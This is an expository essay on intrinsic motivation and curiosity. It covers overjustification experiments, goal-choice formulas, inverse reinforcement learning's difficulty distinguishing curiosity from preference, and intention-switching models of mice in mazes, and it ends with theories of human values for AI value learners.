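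Empowerment is the reward formula closest to autonomy, but it measures how much someone's actions can affect, not whose idea they were. A person who solves puzzles for money has the same control over the pieces as one who solves them for fun. Experiments that Edward Deci published in 1971 suggest that paying people to solve puzzles can make them less interested in solving them unpaid.

Deci had 24 people work on Soma, a puzzle in which the player fits blocks together to match a picture, in three sessions on separate days. In the second session, he offered one group a dollar for each puzzle they solved, and in the third he told them that the money had run out. During each session he left the room for eight minutes and secretly recorded how long each person kept working on the puzzles when they could have read a magazine. Between the first and last sessions, this time fell more in the paid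 group than in the other. With so few people, the difference was only marginally significant.

In Deci's second experiment, at a college newspaper, he paid one of two four-person teams 50 cents per headline for three weeks. Afterwards the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team hardly improved. Deci took speed as a sign of interest, which is questionable because someone who enjoys writing headlines might linger over them. In the third experiment, he praised people for their work on the puzzles instead of paying them. They stayed interested, while people he had not praised became less interested. Ryan and colleagues, who defend the theory, acknowledge that the samples were small and that the groups differed from the start.

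Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found a similar effect in nursery schools in 1973. They selected the half of the children who had shown the most interest in a new drawing activity, according to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (Promberger and Marteau, 2013). Children who had received a reward for drawing later drew less than those who had not.

Deci's explanation drew on the psychologist Richard de Charms, who had argued that people like to feel they are the origins of their actions, not pawns. Payment can weaken that feeling by turning a puzzle into something a person does for the money. Praise that simply tells people they are doing well is less likely to weaken it.

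Most learning programs could not behave this way, because they use the weighted sum of rewards that *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as common. Suppose a puzzle gives someone an intrinsic reward of 3, a magazine gives 2, and both kinds of reward have a weight of 1. A payment of 5 raises the puzzle's total to 8. When the payment stops, the total returns to 3, still above the magazine's 2. If the person takes a while to learn that the money has gone, they should spend more time on the puzzle than they did before the payment. Psychological theories that treated the two motives as additive also predicted a return to the starting point.

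To predict a fall below that point, payment has to change the intrinsic part. One possibility is

$$r = r^{e} + \beta(c)\, r^{i}$$

where $c$ is how controlled the person feels and the weight $\beta$ falls as $c$ rises. Promberger and Marteau describe an economic theory along these lines, in which payment can also strengthen intrinsic motivation in some conditions. But a programmer would still need a way to calculate $c$. The same dollar can feel like a bribe or a compliment, so the formula merely gives autonomy a symbol.

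A fading novelty bonus could more simply explain why people lose interest in puzzles after being paid to solve them. If payment leads people to do more puzzles, the puzzles become familiar and less interesting sooner. Researchers could test this by having paid and unpaid people solve the same puzzles the same number of times. In 1996, Robert Eisenberger and Judy Cameron suggested that people may instead be reacting to the loss of the reward.

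Psychologists have argued for decades about how general the effect is. In 1994, Cameron and David Pierce concluded from a meta-analysis that it was minimal and hardly mattered for education. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, replied that this analysis was seriously flawed and that their own, from 1999, had shown its conclusions to be wrong. Promberger and Marteau compared two large meta-analyses, of 124 and 128 studies, that also disagreed, and traced most of the disagreement to which studies each included and which conditions each analysed separately.

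A central issue was whether to count dull tasks, for which rewards do no harm and may even help. Deci's side argued that the research had always been about interesting activities. This is reasonable, because people have little intrinsic motivation to lose on a dull task, and someone who spends almost no time on it can't spend much less. But a teacher deciding whether to reward pupils also needs to know how rewards affect dull tasks.

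Neither side of the dispute finds that praise or an unexpected reward weakens interest. *How to deal with the unmotivated medical student in small group sessions?* reports that, in one meta-analysis, the harm from rewards was much weaker when people rated their own interest than when researchers timed what they chose to do. The timing of the reward may also matter. *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?* describes experiments by Kaitlin Woolley and colleagues in which a bonus paid straight after a task increased interest in it.

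Outside the laboratory, the effect of money on motivation depends on the behaviour. When day-care centres began fining parents for lateness, parents were late more often, and this continued after the fine ended. But Promberger and Marteau found no sign that payment weakens motivation for healthy behaviour. In 19 trials on smoking, payments helped people quit while the payments lasted, and afterwards the paid groups did no worse than the others. In another study, students paid to go to the gym still went more often than a control group after the payments stopped. These results do not contradict the puzzle experiments, though, because people rarely go to the gym purely for its own sake. Expecting a tangible reward does seem to weaken motivation for interesting tasks, but payment does not weaken motivation in every case.

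Lintunen and colleagues would attribute part of the gap to psychologists. When they tried to match formulas to the need for competence, they found requirements that self-determination theory leaves unstated. For example, an agent that enjoys having an effect must be able to tell which changes it caused. They also found that learning progress suits several aspects of competence: finding a good moment to use a skill, performing at a demanding level, and getting better. This work is useful for competence, but nobody can check a formula for autonomy in the same way until psychologists say more exactly what makes a reward feel controlling.

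### Choosing what to want

People also set themselves goals that serve no obvious purpose. In 2009, for example, Terry Burrows set a world record by cleaning three standard office windows in 9.14 seconds. Some robots choose their own goals too, but usually from a range that a designer has defined.

In *Subjective functions* (December 2025), the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman proposed a formula for choosing goals. His agent makes decisions at two levels. At the lower level, it does ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for reaching its current goal and 0 otherwise. At the upper level, it picks the goal, and its choice depends on its internal state. Gershman calls the quantity that guides this choice a subjective function, because two agents in the same situation can have good reason to choose differently if they have learned different things.

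An agent that simply picked the goal with the highest value would keep choosing whichever one was easiest to reach. Gershman therefore has it maximise expected prediction error:

$$U_g(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \delta_t\right], \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat{V}_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}_g(s_t)$$

Here $\hat{V}_g(s)$ is the agent's estimate of the value of pursuing goal $g$ from state $s$, and $r_t$ and $\gamma$ are the usual reward and discount. The error $\delta_t$ concerns reward, not what the agent senses, and it is positive when things go better than expected. Apart from the reward, each error has the form of Ng and colleagues' shaping bonus, with the estimate as the potential. Successive estimates therefore cancel, provided that they are bounded and the agent does not revise them along the way. What remains is

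$$U_g(s) = V_g(s) - \hat{V}_g(s)$$

which is the true value of pursuing the goal minus the agent's current estimate of it. A goal worth 10 that the agent estimates at 4 attracts it with a strength of 6. Once it has learned to expect 10, the attraction is 0 and it looks for something else. If it expected 13, the attraction would be −3. The agent can't make itself permanently happy by declaring everything rewarding, because its estimates would rise to match.

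An agent that ignored every goal it had mastered would be impractical, so Gershman also allows a mixture of attraction and ordinary value:

$$\alpha V_g(s) + (1-\alpha)\,U_g(s) = V_g(s) - (1-\alpha)\hat{V}_g(s)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the goal worth 10 scores 8 when the agent estimates its worth at 4, and still scores 5 when the estimate is right.

For a fixed goal, subtracting the estimate at the starting point doesn't change which route is best, so the agent may choose an odd goal but should pursue it efficiently. Gershman calls this conditional rationality, a term from work by Junyi Chu and colleagues. The best illustration is an experiment on play that Chu and Laura Schulz published in 2023. They brought four- and five-year-olds into a room where some pencils on the wall were within easy reach and others required a jump. Most children took an easy pencil when asked to fetch one, but they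 tended to choose one they had to jump for when the researchers suggested making a game of it.

In a similar task, a box of stickers lay at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Every child asked to fetch the stickers walked straight to the box, while most of those asked to play followed the spiral. The longer route wastes effort if the goal is to get the stickers, but it makes sense if the game is to follow the line. Even younger children respect the rules of a pretend situation. After watching an adult pretend to squirt toothpaste on one of two toy pigs, two-year-olds cleaned that pig.

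Gershman suggests that children at play choose goals with uncertain results because the results teach them what they can do. The pencil experiment fits this, but it also fits a reward for novelty or learning progress, or a simple liking for jumping. Some children may also have taken the word "play" as a hint to do something unusual. The experiment is better evidence that children invent goals than it is for Gershman's account of how they choose them.

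The formula also raises a difficulty, because an agent that knew a goal was worth 10 would already estimate it at 10. To feel an attraction of 6, the agent must also predict how far its estimate falls short. It might learn, for instance, that new games usually turn out better than it expects. Gershman says that the agent has to anticipate such errors while its estimates stay fixed or change slowly, and that the theory is not yet a practical algorithm.

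Gershman cites a gambling study in which recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy players felt. People also prefer payments that rise over time, sometimes even when the total is lower. Evidence about seeking or avoiding information is harder to interpret. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the genetic test, as the formula predicts for someone whose estimates are too optimistic. Pigeons, by contrast, will accept half as much food if a coloured light signals in advance whether food is coming. Gershman supposes that they underestimate the option with the light. An experiment would have to measure the estimates first, because otherwise the formula can explain both seeking information and avoiding it.

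Expected prediction error also suggests an explanation for Deci's result, while a weighted sum does not. Someone who has come to expect 8 from a puzzle that is now worth 3 would have an expected prediction error of −5, and so would find the puzzle unattractive. The effect should then fade as the person relearns what an unpaid puzzle is like. If the effect instead comes from payment making people feel controlled, it might last longer.

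Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, argue that goals determine what counts as a reward. Finishing a marathon in four hours can delight one runner and disappoint another, depending on the time each had hoped for. People can also treat a completely new and meaningless outcome as a success, and learn from it, if it fits their current goal. Goals also affect what people notice and do. A skier looking for friends and a skier in a slalom race attend to different parts of the same slope and consider different moves.

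Molinaro and Collins treat a reward as a signal of how well someone is doing at their current goal, which blurs the line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. An amateur who paints for pleasure, for example, usually also wants a beautiful painting. People often adopt goals they see others pursuing, so the account gives other people a role that the standard formulas lack, though copying someone's goal is not the same as caring about them. Molinaro and Collins admit that their account is circular, because goals determine rewards and past rewards influence which goals people choose. They think this circularity is real and may help explain how lasting interests, habits and addictions develop. It also makes the account hard to test, since researchers can rarely observe the goal directly.

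Neither account fully explains where a new goal comes from. In its basic form, Gershman's formula ranks states the agent can already represent, whereas a child who decides the floor is lava has made up a rule as well as a place to reach. Gershman notes that the reward could depend on other features, but something still has to supply them. Ady and colleagues mention a machine learning program called IMAGINE as a step toward an answer. It makes up new goals by recombining parts of language, so it can aim for things it has never encountered.

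## Can an observer tell curiosity from preference?

People often act to find something out, to practise or to play, and anyone trying to infer their values from their behaviour can mistake these actions for signs of a lasting preference. For example, someone who sees a child leap from sofa to chair might conclude that the child hates the carpet, when the child is only pretending the floor is lava.

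The main computational method for working backwards from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by looking for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the problem to AI researchers in 1998, and he and others have since proposed the method as a way for machines to learn human values, which are hard to write down.

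The observer needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, start from a common one:

$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto e^{\alpha U(s,a)}$$

Here $U(s,a)$ is the total reward the person expects from action $a$ in situation $s$ if their reward function is $R$, and $\alpha$ measures how reliably they choose the better option. At $\alpha = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\alpha$ grows they come closer to always choosing the best. Bayes' rule then turns a series of observed choices into a judgement about the reward function:

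$$P(R \mid a_1,\dots,a_n) \propto P(R)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

where $P(R)$ is how plausible the reward function seemed before the observer saw anything.

Psychologists use much the same mathematics to describe how people understand each other. According to Bayesian theory of mind, we ask which combination of beliefs and desires would make an action sensible. If a woman walks to a café that has already closed, most of us assume she didn't know it was closed. Steinhardt and Evans point out in an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning that a program that assumes she has full knowledge would infer that she wanted a walk.

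### Ana tries a new café

Suppose Ana usually goes to one café and today tries a new one. On the curiosity hypothesis, she values the old café at 6 and the new one at 5, but gets a one-time bonus of 2 for trying somewhere new. On the preference hypothesis, she values the old café at 5 and the new one at 6, with no bonus. With two options and $\alpha = 1$, the choice rule becomes

$$P(\text{new}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_{\text{new}} - U_{\text{old}})}}$$

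The new café is ahead by 1 under both hypotheses, by 7 to 6 or by 6 to 5, so both give her visit a probability of 0.73, and the observer can't use the visit to tell which is right. An observer who ignored curiosity would count the visit as evidence, at odds of about 2.7 to 1, that Ana prefers the new café. If she tried a different café every Saturday, this observer would infer each time that she probably prefers it to her usual one.

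Her later choices are more useful. Once the bonus has gone, the probability that she returns to the old café is 0.73 under the curiosity hypothesis and 0.27 under the preference hypothesis. Each return multiplies the odds in favour of curiosity by about 2.7, so three returns raise them from even to about 20 to 1.

This works only because the observer knows how Ana's curiosity fades. Other assumptions lead to very different conclusions from the same three returns:

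| How the bonus fades | Chance of a return to the old café if Ana was curious | Odds for curiosity after three returns |
|---|---|---|
| Gone after one visit | 0.73 | 20 to 1 |
| Divided by the square root of the number of visits | 0.40 | 3 to 1 |
| Never | 0.27 | 1 to 1 |

In the middle row, a second visit to the new café would still earn a bonus of 1.4. If the bonus never fades, the two hypotheses will always predict the same choices, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that curiosity signals in machines generally shrink as a state becomes familiar, but this doesn't tell us how quickly Ana's would.

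Perhaps Ana, rather than being curious, expected the new café to be worth 7 and found that it was worth 5. This disappointment hypothesis makes exactly the same predictions as a one-time bonus. An assistant that only books tables at these two cafés can ignore the difference, because the old café is worth more to her either way. The difference matters when a third café opens. If Ana was curious, the bonus should come back, but if she was disappointed, she will go only if she expects the coffee to be good.

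### Watching someone who is still learning

People also explore because they don't yet know what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone trying different ways to arrange a desk. A robot that assumes people like what they choose will learn the wrong arrangement. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly asks for one of several options, and the robot can grant the request or substitute another. The robot sees the requests but not how much the person enjoys the results.

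The robot could simply provide whatever the person has requested most often. This works if the person knows what they like and only occasionally asks for the wrong thing. But Chan and colleagues prove that it can fail permanently if the person is still learning. Suppose Ana knows how good the old café is, knows little about the new one, and always asks for whichever has seemed better so far. Once she and the robot both settle on the old café, neither will ever try the new one again, even if it is better.

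They also found that a better learner is not always easier to help. Someone who returns to a café after every good coffee and leaves after every bad one does poorly alone, because a single bad cup drives them away from even the best café. But if every coffee is either good or bad, a robot helping this person can infer from each request how the last coffee was, and so do as well as the best possible learner that sees the results directly.

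Exploration can even reveal more than settled behaviour. An expert who always picks the best option gives no sign of how much worse the others are. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show that the moment a learner abandons an option can supply this information. One of their learners samples every option in turn and drops any whose average result falls too far behind the leader's. When it drops an option after $n$ tries, the gap between their averages is roughly

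$$\Delta \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n}}$$

where $T$ is the total number of choices it will make. An option that lasted 25 tries was therefore about twice as far behind as one that lasted 100.

The observer has to know the learner's rule, though. Guo and colleagues show that a natural estimate based only on how often the learner tried each option can stay wrong however long the observer watches. Some exploration also contains no information about preferences. If Ana visits cafés at random for a month and then settles on one, an observer learns nothing about her tastes from that month, because she would have made the same visits whatever the coffee was like.

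Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, asked how much an observer can learn without knowing the exact rule. They first assumed only that the learner's average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the learner by guessing that the latest choice is the best one. But the researchers proved that, under this assumption, no method can reliably recover how much the learner values each option. If the learner follows the exponential choice rule above, using estimates that approach the true values quickly enough, the observer can recover the values, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice. The observer may also be able to closely match the learner's probabilities of choosing each option, but this is still a conjecture.

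Under both assumptions, the learner eventually stops exploring. A person who regularly tries new films for fun, long after discovering that they love thrillers, fits neither assumption unless the observer counts novelty as part of the reward.

### Why more behaviour may not help

The odds of 20 to 1 depended on two things the observer never saw: that Ana usually chooses what is better for her, and that her curiosity lasts for one visit. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what happens without assumptions of this kind. They divide a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour $\pi$:

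$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Suppose Ana goes back to the old café every day. She may like it and choose well, hate it and reliably choose what she hates, want nothing and act purely from habit, or value doing exactly what she does. All four explanations fit every visit, and they would still fit if the observer knew what she would do in every possible situation.

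Scientists usually handle this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. By that measure, the account in which Ana wants nothing is among the simplest, because the program only has to list her behaviour and attach a reward of zero. The account in which she hates the café is about as simple as the one in which she likes it, since reversing the sign of the reward and the direction of the planner turns one into the other.

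They also argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of a person would be longer than these empty ones. It would have to include many details about bias, such as how much an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate and, separately, for wine.

The proof assumes a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short, which seems a mild assumption. A more serious objection is that people judge each other's motives every day and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and say a machine would need some too. So the result leaves open the possibility of inferring values, but not from behaviour and simplicity alone.

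Curiosity raises the same problem in a small way. Ana's bonus of 2 could belong to her reward function, because she enjoys discovering places, or to her planner, because trying places is how she finds good coffee. Her visits may be identical either way. But an assistant that told her where the best coffee was would help her if she was exploring to find good coffee, and spoil her fun if she enjoyed the discovery itself.

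The assumptions also have to be nearly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard choice models before the method infers the wrong reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild departures can cause very large errors. These mathematical results show what can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does with real people.

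Steinhardt and Evans give a more everyday example, in which Alice has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last one. They gave her choices to a program that modeled her as rational apart from random slips. After six days of delay, the program assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. A second program, which allowed that she might give too much weight to immediate effort, never assigned this a high probability.

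Their other example is more worrying for anyone studying intrinsic motivation. Someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that models the person as enjoying boring work will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A program that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong could easily score lower. The reverse mistake seems just as likely. Someone who practises the piano every evening for pleasure looks a lot like someone preparing for an exam, until the exam is over.

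Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's program could account for false beliefs and temptation as well as preferences. It was given three trips by an imaginary person, who ate at a doughnut shop on two and at a vegetarian café on the other. It put the probability that they preferred the café at 0.59, because on one of the doughnut trips they had been heading for the café and passed the shop on the way. A version without temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts. The researchers then asked 120 people to rate explanations of similar trips. People rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest, but the list also included a wish for variety, which had come up often enough in a pilot study to be added. The program could not infer a wish for variety because it had no way to represent one.

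### What outside evidence could add

Ana's first visit doesn't help the observer tell curiosity from preference, so any other evidence has a large effect at that point. Suppose that on the way she says she just wants to see what the place is like, and that people say this four times as often when they are curious as when they already expect to prefer a café. The odds for curiosity are then 4 to 1 before she orders, and one return to the old café raises them to about 11 to 1.

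An observer could also look at how Ana treats other new things. If she buys unfamiliar fruit and takes new routes home, a bonus for novelty becomes more plausible. Experiments on groups of people could suggest how fast such a bonus usually fades, although they have not settled which formula best describes human curiosity. The observer might also learn from Ana's other known values.

Seeing her do something that provides information but no coffee, such as reading the menu in the window, would be especially useful. If she then walks on satisfied, she probably wanted to know what the café was like more than she wanted to drink there. Mindermann and Armstrong's result still applies, since talking and reading menus are behaviour too. The observer still has to assume that people usually mean what they say and look at what interests them, but those assumptions are easier to defend and test than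 a guess about the size of a bonus the observer cannot see.

### Do mice in a maze have an "explore" mode?

Researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to real exploration, though mostly in animals. A popular dataset comes from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), in which mice ran freely in a dark maze that later studies represent as 127 connected points. The mice made about 2,000 decisions an hour and learned the way to a hidden water spout after only about ten drinks. Ten mice were thirsty and ten were not. The spout gave the thirsty mice water at most once every 90 seconds, so they had plenty of time for other things between drinks.

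A single reward function describes such behaviour badly, because a mouse that wanted water a minute ago may now want to go home. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) therefore models the mouse as switching between several intentions, each with its own map of how rewarding every move is at every place. The program starts with rough maps. It estimates which intention was active at each step, redraws each map to fit the steps assigned to it, and repeats the process until the results stabilise. The researchers choose the number of intentions, and they label each one after looking at its map.

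When set to use two intentions, the program inferred that the thirsty mice had one that led to the water, which Zhu and colleagues called "thirsty", and one that led back to the entrance, which they called "tired". For the other mice, it inferred a "tired" intention and an "exploring" one, in which they lingered in the maze. The exploring intention was likely early in a run and then gave way to the tired one. The program predicted moves better than an earlier method in which intentions blend smoothly into one another.

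Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replaced the rule for switching between intentions with a small neural network that keeps a record of what the mouse has done so far. Their model, PRISM, found three intentions in the thirsty mice: water, home and explore. On runs not used in training, its log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier model, SWIRL, so PRISM gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of about 52%, and SWIRL about 48%. A random guess among the four possible moves would get 25%.

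However, the test score may overstate how well PRISM predicts the mouse's moves. Sheng and colleagues describe the network that assigns intentions as receiving the mouse's current move as well as its position. If they calculated the test score in the same way, the network's input included the move it was helping to predict.

The explore mode seems to be a label for whatever the other two modes don't cover, rather than a description of curiosity. PRISM's explore map has no dominant destination, and its preferred moves are less certain than in the other modes. The researchers chose three intentions partly because the maze has two obvious events, drinking and going home, which left one mode for everything else. The map also attaches fixed rewards to moves at particular places. It contains no count of visits, no prediction error and no measure of what the mouse has learned, so it can't represent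 a corridor becoming less interesting.

The scores also kept improving as Sheng and colleagues allowed more intentions:

| Number of intentions | Log-likelihood on new runs | Typical probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.76 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.65 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.59 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.55 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.52 | 59% |

The gains get smaller after three intentions, but the table doesn't show that exploration is a natural unit. When the team applied PRISM to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, the fit also improved up to six intentions. Those beyond the fourth captured brief gripper adjustments that were hard to name, so a better fit doesn't mean that the model has found a motive.

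Some evidence points the other way. In the mice that weren't thirsty, exploring faded during a run, as curiosity should, although tiredness would have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water at a time. The researchers switched the working spout whenever a mouse was doing well. In the mode they called "exploration", which occurred mostly in the few trials after a switch, the mouse tended to choose the opposite spout from last time, whether or not it had just got water. It chose correctly 56% of the time in this mode, compared with 86% when it was exploiting what it knew. Exploration here was a recognisable pattern rather than a label for leftover behaviour, but a mouse that alternates out of habit would produce the same pattern.

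For now, "explore" is closer to a label than a model of curiosity. Researchers could put one of the curiosity formulas into the explore mode and check whether it predicts new runs better than a fixed map does. They could also alter one corridor halfway through. A curious mouse should go back to look, which a fixed map would not predict. Sheng and colleagues already tested PRISM on a simulated agent whose hidden frustration made it change goals, and PRISM tracked the changes well. A similar test on a simulated mouse with a known novelty bonus would show whether PRISM can recover curiosity.

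Other work on mice specifies the motive in advance. *Chronic nicotine increases midbrain dopamine neuron activity* models mice choosing among places that gave a reward 25%, 50% or 100% of the time. The model has one number for how well a mouse distinguishes good options from bad and another, an "uncertainty bonus", for how much it prefers uncertain ones. The bonus could turn out to be zero, so the model can fail to find the motive, which is hardly possible when a mode is named after the fact. But whether a mouse approaches something new depends on more than curiosity. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, model mice that differ in the rewards and threats they expect and in how much risk they will accept. A mouse that stays away from a new object may be just as curious as the others but more afraid.

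### How people recognise a search for information

The maze models use only which way the mouse went. A person watching someone else has much more information, including how that person moves. In *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023) asked whether people can tell what someone is trying to find out. An epistemic action is one that a person takes to learn something, such as dipping a toe in a pool to test the temperature.

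Sixteen people were filmed shaking a closed box, once to guess how many coins were inside and once to guess the shape of a single object. Then 100 other people watched silent pairs of these videos and judged which video showed which task. They were right 76.2% of the time, where chance was 50%. In a harder version of the game, most players got at least one answer wrong, but observers were still right 65.9% of the time. Observers could tell the tasks apart even when a player had failed at both, so they were recognizing what the players were trying to learn, not whether they had learned it.

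Coins and a single solid object might move differently in a box, so in a third experiment the box always held the same 20 small cubes, though the players didn't know this. Observers were right 63.7% of the time, and they did equally well in a fourth experiment, where the researchers told them very little about the game. Players often shook the box up and down to judge number and tilted it from side to side to judge shape. In the last experiment, the researchers asked observers why the people were shaking the boxes, and 75% said without prompting that they were looking for information.

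A follow-up, *Learning looks different from doing* (2025), is closer to Ana's case. Some people shook a box to learn what it held, and others shook it to achieve something, such as shuffling the contents. Observers who watched videos of them could tell the two apart from the movements alone, even when the researchers didn't tell them which actions to expect. When they mislabelled a video, they more often confused two kinds of learning, or two kinds of doing, than learning with doing. People therefore seem to group actions by whether their purpose is to learn.

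Children also use effort as a clue. Aboody, Zhou and Jara-Ettinger (2021), in *In Pursuit of Knowledge*, showed four- and five-year-olds a strong puppet that lifted boxes easily and a weak one that struggled. In one experiment, both puppets declined to lift a box to see what was underneath. When asked which puppet already knew, 75% of the 48 children chose the strong one. In another experiment, with 48 other children, both puppets lifted the box, and two-thirds said the weak one had really wanted to know.

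The reasoning resembles inverse reinforcement learning in which the agent values knowledge. Suppose lifting the box takes the strong puppet 1 unit of effort and the weak puppet 5. If both lift it, the weak puppet must value knowing at 5 or more, while the strong one may value it at only 1. If both decline, the weak puppet might still be quite curious, but the strong one must hardly care, perhaps because she already knows. In control experiments the puppets never got the chance to lift the second box, and the results suggest that the children weren't simply assuming that strong puppets know more.

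The puppets got nothing from lifting the box except a look underneath, so their effort showed how much they wanted to know what was there. Effort is harder to interpret when an action brings both information and something else. If Ana crosses town in the rain to try the new café, she must want to go very much, but the journey doesn't show how much of that is curiosity and how much is the hope of better coffee.

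Recognising that an action is epistemic also doesn't establish that it is intrinsically motivated. Croom and colleagues' players wanted to know what was in the box because the experimenters had asked them to find out. Someone reading the menu in a café window may be curious, or may need somewhere to take a client for lunch. An observer could tell which by checking whether she still stops to read menus when she has no lunch to arrange.

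## What must a theory of human values include to use these models?

Suppose an observer has worked out that Ana reads café menus out of curiosity. To plan a holiday for her, the observer would also need to know how much curiosity matters to her compared with everything else she cares about, and what she would think of places she has never seen. Formulas for curiosity can't supply this alone, so they have to be part of a wider theory of what people value.

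### Are preferences enough?

The simplest theory is that a person's values are their preferences, meaning which of two things they would choose. Economists have done well with this idea because it lets them predict what people buy without knowing why. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising a single quantity, called utility. On this view curiosity needs no special treatment. If Ana likes discovering places, she will prefer a holiday with more places to discover, and the observer only has to learn that preference.

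In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) agrees that treating preferences as black boxes is useful but argues that it hides too much. One of his examples is the Less Is More test, in which a child points at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, then gets the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five even though they understand the rule. An observer who equated choices with values would conclude that they want fewer treats.

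Another example is American land law, which once gave landowners control of the air above their land with no upper limit. Aeroplanes made this unworkable, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld Congress's decision to treat the airways as public. Someone who knew that landowners preferred unlimited ownership, but not why, couldn't have judged whether the change did the landowners much harm.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change with time and context. They still think it is reasonable to learn a reward function for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. That seems right for an assistant that only books café tables. Larger decisions require a theory of values even if, as a defender of preferences could say, what counts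 is what Ana would prefer if she were fully informed about every possible future. Nobody can observe those preferences, and an observer would need such a theory to predict them.

### Values as concepts coloured by feeling

Sotala's own theory builds on the value function, a learner's forecast of the future reward from each situation. A person never meets exactly the same situation twice, so the brain has to group similar ones. Sotala suggests that concepts do this grouping, and that a concept covering situations that were rewarding in the past takes on a pleasant feeling, or affect. He defines human values as these concepts. For example, someone who has spent many good evenings with friends comes to feel warmly about friendship and to value it for itself.

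His evidence comes from several fields. When a DeepMind program learned to play Space Invaders, its internal representations of two screens were close together if the screens had similar values, even if they looked different. Feelings also spread much as a learner's forecasts do. A person who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then start to dread any occasion when someone might suggest one. The first example shows that learning from reward can organise situations by value, but not that people use feelings to do it. The second is closer to the claim, though other theories of fear could also explain it.

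Sotala uses Singh and colleagues' optimal rewards to explain why people value play for its own sake, even if it has never brought them food or praise.

Pleasure is hard to use as a guide to values, however, because liking and wanting depend on different brain processes, and drugs or other interventions can change one without the other. Sotala focuses on liking, because wanting something without liking it looks more like a compulsion than a value. He describes this choice as a preliminary conjecture.

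He also lists eight criteria for judging any theory of this kind. It should be psychologically realistic, allow for differences between people, make testable predictions and fit with existing theories. It should also represent any value a person might hold, handle inner conflict, follow values as they change, and extend them to new circumstances. By his own assessment, his theory does well on variety and change, explains inner conflict only in part, and is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. None of the eight criteria covers what the person already knows, which matters greatly for curiosity.

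### Inferring values from other values

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) is mainly about how to extend someone's known values to new circumstances. De Font-Reaulx has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, so no amount of watching him would have revealed that he doesn't want one there. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either. We infer such preferences because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values, such as health.

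He proposes that the value of an outcome $o$ to a person is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is the value of $o$ in itself and each $x_i$ is another outcome that $o$ makes more or less likely. The impact on an outcome $x$ is the difference that $o$ makes to its expected value:

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\big]$$

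Here $\neg$ means "not", and $P$ is how likely the person thinks something is. De Font-Reaulx adds that $P$ should describe what $o$ would cause, so a mere correlation doesn't count.

His example is a woman called Miriam who is thinking about a flu vaccination. Suppose that flu is worth −100 to her and no flu is worth 0, and that she believes vaccination would cut her chance of catching it from 0.4 to 0.1. The impact is then

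$$(-100 \times 0.1) - (-100 \times 0.4) = 30$$

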